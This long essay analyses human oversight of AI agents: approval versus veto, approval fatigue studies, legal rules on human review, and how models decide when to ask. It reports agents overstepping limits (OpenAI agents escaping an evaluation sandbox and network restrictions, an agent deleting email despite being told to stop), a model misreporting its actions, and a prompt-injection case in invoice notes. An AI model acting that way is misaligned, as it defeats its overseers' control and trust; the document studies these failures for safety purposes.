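A system should move back a stage more quickly than it moves forward. One serious error in 250 cases doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, since it raises the upper limit on the error rate only from 1.2% to 1.9%. But restoring prior review only takes some of physicians' time and delays patients, while waiting for statistical proof lets more errors through. In the care-pathway pilots, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent authority and returns every case to human review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic step, although the office can demand a plan from the company or end the pilot.

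Phase 3 sampling would be slow to detect a decline. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month and its serious error rate rose to 1%, a 5% sample would contain 50 renewals and would include no serious errors in about six months out of ten. The state would need other warnings, such as a rise in referrals from pharmacists or in hospital visits. The patient's regular doctor might be the first to notice a problem, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert that doctor to a renewal. Doctronic sends the information to Surescripts and leaves the patient to pass it on.

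A change to the system is also a reason to return to an earlier phase, even if nothing has gone wrong. The agreement provides for regular updates, and Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than they faced at the start. Some of the phase 1 results would then come from a version no longer in use. Doctronic could run each new version on past cases before release, and any group of drugs for which its decisions changed could return to phase 1.

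## Does human approval or veto stop bad actions?

Returning a group of drugs to phase 1 protects patients only if the physicians who approve renewals notice the bad renewals. Chemical plant operators and airline pilots supervised machines long before AI agents existed, and they often did it badly for reasons that had little to do with how hard they tried.

### What automation leaves for people to do

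Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave people with the rest, which is usually watching for rare failures and taking over when one happens.

People are poor at monitoring. Experiments on vigilance going back to 1950 show that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can probably also click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

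Automation also makes people worse at taking over when it fails. An expert who has spent years watching a plant run itself loses the fine timing that manual control requires, and may make the process swing back and forth when trying to steady it. The plant needs more skill than usual at that moment, because something has gone wrong. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to a sudden failure doesn't have time for that.

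Bainbridge's third point applies most directly to expert systems. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task. "Impossible" is a little too strong, since a clerk can spot a payment with two extra zeros without being better than the program at detecting fraud. But it does describe the task of a physician reviewing a system that covers more drug interactions than the physician knows.

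Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), adds an explanation based on attention. People become complacent, checking a machine less carefully than its reliability warrants, when their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts do this too, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. People approving an AI agent's actions usually have competing tasks, because they use the agent to free themselves for other work.

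### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with Claude Code that tested whether human approval stops bad actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

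Only 143 testers refused it, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to anyone planning to have a human review what an automatic check lets through. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, about 5%. At the rate they caught the other commands, they would have caught about 16, so the ones auto mode missed were evidently harder for people too. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

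Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. The early figure doesn't have this problem, and it is perhaps more worrying, because about five testers in six approved a dangerous command before they had much reason to be tired.

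Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results. It used them to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans, and in October it said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't harm anything they cared about. A programmer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The experiment tested only one kind of decision, on a single command per person. It gives good evidence that people miss dangerous commands in a stream of routine ones, but much weaker evidence about how a specialist would treat one important request a day.

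An approval rate can't show how carefully people read permission prompts unless we also know how many of the requests were bad. In real use, Anthropic's users approve 97% of prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click without reading. But if only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower its percentage even if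 auto mode were no safer.

Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about attacks on AI agents, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that would do harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version of auto mode, found that when it was unclear how much the user had authorised, auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported.

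### When people catch more

Other experiments differ too much from Anthropic's to count as replications, but they suggest when people do better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

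That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Yan described each action in plain language, so participants didn't have to work out what a command would do. They also saw only 18 requests, more than a third of them excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. People check more carefully when they keep finding problems. Anthropic's version is closer to real use in this respect, because people would soon abandon an agent that overstepped in a third of its actions. The two rates also measure slightly different things. Most of Yan's participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would be happy with.

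Yan mainly tested whether people do better when they write rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant made a request, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't confirm this. Some participants also joined after the random assignment had ended. Still, the result is a reason for caution about preset criteria, because the protection from an "ask" rule depends entirely on the person who answers.

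Programmers who are careful about an agent's code aren't necessarily careful about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a later code review won't catch it.

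Knowing about the risks didn't make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests. The figures are self-reported, and people seldom exaggerate their carelessness, so the true figures may be higher.

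### What the reviewer sees

Approval can also fail because users turn off the prompts or because the prompts lack the information a careful person would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script.

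In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which the requested action is harmless by itself. A user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

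The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided them among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
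| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. In the last version, reviewers read, for example, that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor, and they compare this with the instruction themselves. They did better with this version than with the log, but with 20 people per version the difference could have been chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

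Even with the best screen, reviewers let through nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, and they had the advantage that half of all requests were harmful. Better screens also take longer to review, so someone who gets 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the last version, compared with 27 with the first. Few people would keep that up for long if nearly every request turned out to be harmless.

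### Reviewing the plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A user may reject a plan just because they want the steps in a different order, so the difference doesn't mean that people review plans 13 times as carefully. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in plans, so nobody knows how many its users would have caught.

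There are still good reasons to expect people to judge plans better than individual commands. A job has one plan but perhaps hundreds of commands, so reviewing the plan is less tiring. The plan also arrives before the agent acts, when changing direction is still easy. Like LookOut's questions, it is mostly about what the user wants. The developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues intervened most often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason.

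Plans also tend to contain more useful information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plan summaries and previews of file changes were the most informative displays. Most approval prompts in commercial products showed a raw command on a single line. The previews seem to help, since developers in Wu and Wermke's study who inspected changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands and requests for sensitive files.

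Rejecting a plan also rules out more than rejecting a command. If a user refuses to let an agent upload a file to one website, the agent may try another. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. They also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired. An agent that learns from its user's clicks could otherwise treat careless approvals as permanent permission.

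But a plan can't include what the agent hasn't yet encountered. In the invoice example, any sensible user would have approved a plan to check the invoices and send the totals, because the trouble began only when the agent read the supplier's note. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions beforehand or reliably catch its errors by checking the results afterwards, so people have to supervise while it works. The premise is sound, but people supervise poorly, so it supports automatic checks during the work at least as well as human ones.

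Showing people an agent's assumptions doesn't necessarily help them check its work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. With an ordinary log of steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and became more confident, but they were no more accurate.

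A sensible division is for people to approve the plan and for fixed rules or a second model to check the individual commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be right, because such requests are rare enough to get proper attention, but Anthropic's own experiment gives little support for relying on human review. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they were fresh.

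### Approval and veto under time pressure

Approval and veto would stop the same bad actions if people had unlimited time and reviewed every request. They differ when people don't get to a request before the deadline.

Suppose a supervisor looks at half of the requests in time, recognises 13.6% of the bad ones they look at, and never refuses a good one. With approval, a bad action goes ahead only if the supervisor looks at it and misses the problem:

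> 0.5 × 0.864 = 43.2%

Approval therefore stops 56.8% of bad actions. With a veto, the supervisor has to look at the action and recognise the problem to stop it:

> 0.5 × 0.136 = 6.8%

Approval seems far safer than a veto because it stops 56.8% of bad actions, but 50 of those percentage points come from requests that nobody looked at. It also stops half of the good actions, which a veto would have let through. When supervisors are this bad at spotting problems, the choice between approval and veto mostly determines what happens when nobody is paying attention. A company that can tolerate delays should choose approval.

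To use a veto, people also need to know when to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) interviewed eight people about supervising agents, including one that let them take over its screen at any moment. Six said they were still unsure when to check. They could easily miss an error if they looked away, so they had to keep watching, and like Bainbridge's operators, they would struggle to stay attentive after half an hour. One participant preferred doing the work to checking every step. The researchers then had the agent stop for confirmation at points chosen according to its accuracy and the time needed to redo its work. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 people who later tried this preferred it to a single check at the end. Their preference doesn't show that they caught more errors.

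Human approval and veto both fail if the agent can ignore them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only text for the model to interpret. To be effective, an approval step has to withhold the agent's access to the inbox until the user agrees, and a veto has to cut off that access whether or not the model responds.

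Bainbridge suggests dividing failures by how much time they allow. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely wait several minutes while someone works out what is wrong, that person can take charge. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the damage would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. For failures between these extremes, people can gain some time with responses they have practised until they are automatic, which requires frequent training on a realistic simulator. Hardly anyone who supervises an AI agent gets such training.

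### When an approval counts in law

A company may also need a human in the process for legal reasons, whether or not that person catches any bad decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The article allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company could try to get around the rule by having an employee click "approve" on each of the computer's decisions.

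In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which had given a lender information about a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every instance. The Court of Justice reasoned that if the score didn't count as a decision, there would be a gap in borrowers' legal protection, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could deny responsibility for the refusal.

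Under this ruling, advice can legally count as a decision even when a human formally has the last word. The court didn't specify how strong the advice's influence has to be. A high rate of agreement isn't conclusive because the scores may usually be right, which is also why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. It would be more informative to check how often the bank's staff depart from a low score when other facts in the file favour the applicant. If they never do, the review has no effect. European data protection authorities had already advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

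The United Kingdom has since adopted a similar rule in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. That would permit more automated decisions, but it would keep the word "solely" and so leave open what counts as sufficient human involvement.

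Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Awareness of the bias may not help much, judging by the developers who knew about security incidents and approved more anyway. The article sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch, so a provider could meet every item on the list with a reviewer as weak as Anthropic's testers. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

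Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. MYCIN's HOW command, which traced each conclusion to particular rules and laboratory results, would have largely met that condition. A language model can supply guidelines and patient data for the clinician to check, but its account of its own reasoning is a poor basis for review.

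The condition requires only that the software make review possible, so software can meet it even if the clinician never reviews the basis. But the Food and Drug Administration, which applies the law, says in its guidance that software for urgent decisions generally fails the condition, because a clinician who has to act at once has no time to review the basis.

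## How do AI models judge when to ask and when to act?

A person can approve or veto an agent's action only if they hear about it first. If no rule requires the agent to ask, whether they hear about it depends on the model's tendency to stop, ask, give a warning or carry on. Written criteria always leave some cases without such a rule, as when a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job".

Developers use training to shape when a model asks and when it acts. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing the behaviour they want, and both admit that their models don't always behave that way.

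### What the two companies ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of the developer who built the product, and those of the user. Defaults come last, and a model can drop them when the context suggests that the user wants something else. Text inside files, web pages and tool results has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some.

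In September 2025 OpenAI added two principles for agents, summarised in its *Model Release Notes*. The first compares the agent to a consultant working under a contract. It may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. Under the second, which covers side effects, the agent should prefer reversible steps, disrupt as little as possible, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. The notes on later revisions, up to August 2026, mention no change to either principle.

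Agents have to rely on "implicit agreement" for many of their actions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the outside world. Someone who asks an agent to book a morning train to Leeds doesn't want to be asked about every departure. But the more details an agent may fill in, the more of its actions it can treat as agreed.

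Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* grants that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of, but objects that they fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic therefore keeps a small number of absolute prohibitions and otherwise asks Claude to work out what the person most plausibly wants, reading the request "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and it notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Anthropic bases this limit on scope on the user's wishes, whereas OpenAI bases it on the user's agreement.

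Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it also lists asking more questions than necessary on simple agent tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. This balance is difficult because a task can look simple until the agent is halfway through it. Anthropic also says that being unhelpful is never automatically the safe choice, whereas OpenAI has its models default to inaction if two of the top-level rules conflict. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, since most tasks involve no such conflict and Anthropic wants Claude to stop whenever Anthropic tells it to.

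Anthropic says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is poor, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way. Claude may decline part of a task, but it must not secretly do a worse job. The user's right to decide covers matters "within their own life and purview". Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to take actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks for them. Claude has to judge where the user's purview ends and how much harm is too much.

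OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty and give users what they need to make their own informed decisions. It also has models disregard instructions they suspect are mistaken. This helps if the user typed the wrong folder name, but if the user meant what they typed, it is hard to reconcile with their right to decide. A model that isn't sure which has happened would do better to ask.

### Tidying a shared folder

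Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder that five people share. Most of the 400 files are the user's own, but 30 old drafts list a colleague, Priya, as author. The folder also contains a text file that reads "Anything over a year old can go."

Under either document, the agent can start without asking. Reading the folder changes nothing. Sorting the user's files into subfolders is what "tidy" normally means, and it is easy to undo. The agent should still tell the user if moving a file has broken a link that colleagues use.

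Under the Model Spec, the note has no authority by default, but in October 2025 OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The note might therefore justify moving old files to an archive, but not deleting Priya's drafts, since losing them could easily be an unintended side effect. Anthropic has Claude treat instructions in a document as information, so the note is some evidence that the team once agreed to clear out old files, but it doesn't show who wrote it or whether Priya agreed.

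Without the note, an agent following OpenAI's first principle has to decide whether the user agreed to any deletion. The word "tidy" is poor evidence of that, and OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Claude should reach the same result by considering what the user probably wanted and how the deletion would affect Priya. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to the interests of people who aren't giving it instructions, such as third parties in a conversation, and the same reasoning covers an absent colleague.

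The agent should sort the other files, leave the 30 drafts alone, and ask one question about all of the drafts. Thirty separate questions would risk approval fatigue. If nobody answers, the drafts stay where they are.

Suppose the user replies "delete them". The agent has the explicit agreement OpenAI's principle requires, but the user may have no right to destroy Priya's only copies. The agent should point this out and offer to archive them instead. If the user explains that Priya has left and handed over the project, the agent should go ahead. If the user only repeats the instruction, the agent has to judge how likely it is that the files are the user's to delete, and how bad the loss would be if they aren't. A company that doesn't want to depend on that judgement can set the folder's permissions so an agent working for one person can't delete another person's files.

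### How often Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, behaves in ordinary use. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on harder tasks, but the increase was smaller.

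Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to request missing passwords or access (12%), and to get approval before an action (11%). This mix is fairly encouraging because most people can say which of two approaches they prefer, while the testers in Anthropic's later experiment were very bad at spotting a dangerous command in an approval prompt.

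Experienced users gave Claude more autonomy than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of Claude's turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic suggests that someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something goes wrong.

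That is plausible, but few of the common reasons for interrupting were closely related to danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because they found Claude slow or excessive (17%). Experienced users evidently follow the work, but this is only weak evidence that they would notice a harmful command in time. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

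Claude itself classified the difficulty of the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and privacy restrictions kept the researchers from checking the data by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as planning mode may affect the results. The data cover one company's product between late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default.

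The study also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones, so the model's own decision to stop matters most on the hardest tasks. Claude judged 0.8% of all the actions irreversible. An agent that asked only about those actions would rarely interrupt people, provided it could recognise them beforehand.

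A model that asks twice as many questions on hard tasks may still ask too few. If those tasks have five times as many gaps in the information provided, the model is leaving more of them unfilled. To check whether a model asks enough, researchers need tasks in which they know what information is missing.

### Whether models ask for the right facts

*LHAW* (2026) creates underspecified tasks by removing information from complete instructions. The missing information may be the goal, a constraint, the data source or background knowledge. Some gaps make the task fail, some lead to a valid result that the user didn't want, and some do no harm, so the best agent wouldn't ask about every gap.

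*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on incomplete tasks from a simulated workplace and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. Each model ran 100 sessions.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through its actions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never asked |

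Newer models have since replaced all three, but the three differed widely. A company that switches models may change how often its staff get questions, even if its written criteria stay the same. Late questions are also a concern, because an agent that first asks when it is halfway through may already have built a lot of work on a wrong guess. In the shared folder, it might have moved 200 files.

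Asking many questions isn't enough if they are the wrong ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues (*From Questions to Decisions*, 2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. They withheld facts that would change the best plan, and mixed in similarly worded facts that would not. For instance, a nurse being unable to work on Friday night affects the rota, unless the ward is closed that night.

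Depending on the model, first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5% to 28% when the model had all the facts from the start. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning. When the models went on to look for the missing facts, they uncovered 39% to 52% of those that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better at finding useful facts than useless ones. Some wasted questions are unavoidable, because an agent may not know whether a fact matters until it hears the answer, but a good planner should favor useful facts more than these models did.

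Training may be part of the explanation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that without an explicit signal for reducing uncertainty, models fall back on safe, generic questions that reveal little. "Could you tell me more about what you need?" is one example. Information gain is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. If n possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits, and a question that settles which one is true gains all of them.

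An agent that chooses questions by information gain alone can still ask the wrong one. Suppose the agent tidying the folder doesn't know which of eight naming styles the user prefers, or whether it may delete Priya's drafts. If the possible answers to each question are equally likely, asking about names gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and asking about the drafts gains log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The agent should ask about the drafts, because the user can fix bad file names later but may never recover the only copy of a document. As with the invoices, the value of a question depends on the loss it could prevent as well as on how uncertain the agent is.

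Questions also take up the user's time and attention. *LHAW* therefore varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be, and measures how much the agent's performance improves per question. Improvement per question is a better target for developers than the number of questions, which an agent can raise by asking about everything.

Whether a model asks or acts may also depend on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares combinations of models and harnesses, the programs that give models their tools and run them. Each complete task has six variants in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. The researchers compare each combination's scores on the variants with its score on the complete task, which helps to separate trouble with missing information from a general lack of skill. A company choosing an agent should test the model in the harness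 it plans to use.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An agent may also know its limits and exceed them anyway, as happened outside the laboratory in 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that during the summer, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to work offline during training, got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

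According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software alerted OpenAI to the September breach after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The software detected the breach fairly quickly, but an agent can do a lot in two hours. For its most capable models, OpenAI then paused training, testing and other work that involved tools.

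On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was not involved in the 20 September breach. In internal tests it sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

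The same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training could easily create this conflict if it rewards finished tasks and gives no credit for a well-judged question, because a model that stops to ask will then look like one that gave up. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation, and Digital Trends reports that the company planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

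OpenAI had added the principle of an agreed scope to its Model Spec a year earlier, so writing the rule down was clearly not enough to produce the behaviour. The company deserves credit for finding the problem in tests before release, but the press accounts give no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the model overstepped. OpenAI withheld that model, but Mint also describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks.

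The inaccurate accounts may be the hardest fault to work around. OpenAI's second principle depends on the agent disclosing its side effects, and users who check an agent's work afterwards usually start with its summary. People should therefore check important actions against records that the agent can't write or edit. In the shared folder, that means checking the storage system's deletion log before believing that Priya's drafts are safe.

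## Is a machine that only advises safer than one that acts?

OpenAI's agents could get into Hugging Face's systems only because they had tools that reached the network. A system that can do nothing except answer questions can't break into a company or delete Priya's drafts, whatever it concludes about them. The argument for keeping machines in that role runs like this:

1. A machine's conclusion does no harm until somebody or something acts on it.
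2. If a human has to take the action, the human can refuse.
3. So a machine that only answers questions can't do harm that people haven't accepted.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "oracle" for a machine that only advises, and distinguishes it from systems that carry out commands or pursue goals in the world. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in 2012 that he called "tool AI". *Tools versus agents* quotes his explanation that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives.

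His model was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, but anyone reading a tool's list would reject it.

### Answers that change what people do

An answer can do harm through its effect on the reader. In the exchange *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, one participant imagines a program that has to eliminate a patient's disease and does so by producing a prognosis so terrifying that the patient kills himself. The reply is that a true tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents it, so it would have no reason to frighten anyone. Separating the two choices is a useful design rule, but developers break it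 when they train a language model on users' approval, because approval depends partly on presentation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much text alone can persuade people. Participants discussed a British policy question with a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by 21p.

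The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

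These models had instructions to persuade, which a well-designed adviser would not have, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. The AI's influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But a decision-maker who has approved a payment can't recover the money by changing her mind months later. Shorter answers might reduce this influence, although even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion.

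An honest answer can also bring about what it predicts. Suppose a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail. Depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the system had predicted that the bank would survive, they would have left their money there, and it would have survived. Either prediction would come true once published, so requiring the system to be accurate doesn't determine which one it should give. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, along with a worse one, in which an oracle that maximised its long-run accuracy might do well by making the world easier to predict.

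### When people can refuse but don't

A human can refuse bad advice only after recognising it. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the prime factors of a large number. But a 100,000-line program is hard to check, and running one that the adviser wrote comes close to letting the adviser act. A summary can also omit the one drawback that would have mattered to the reader, and people who rely too heavily on the adviser are less likely to look for it.

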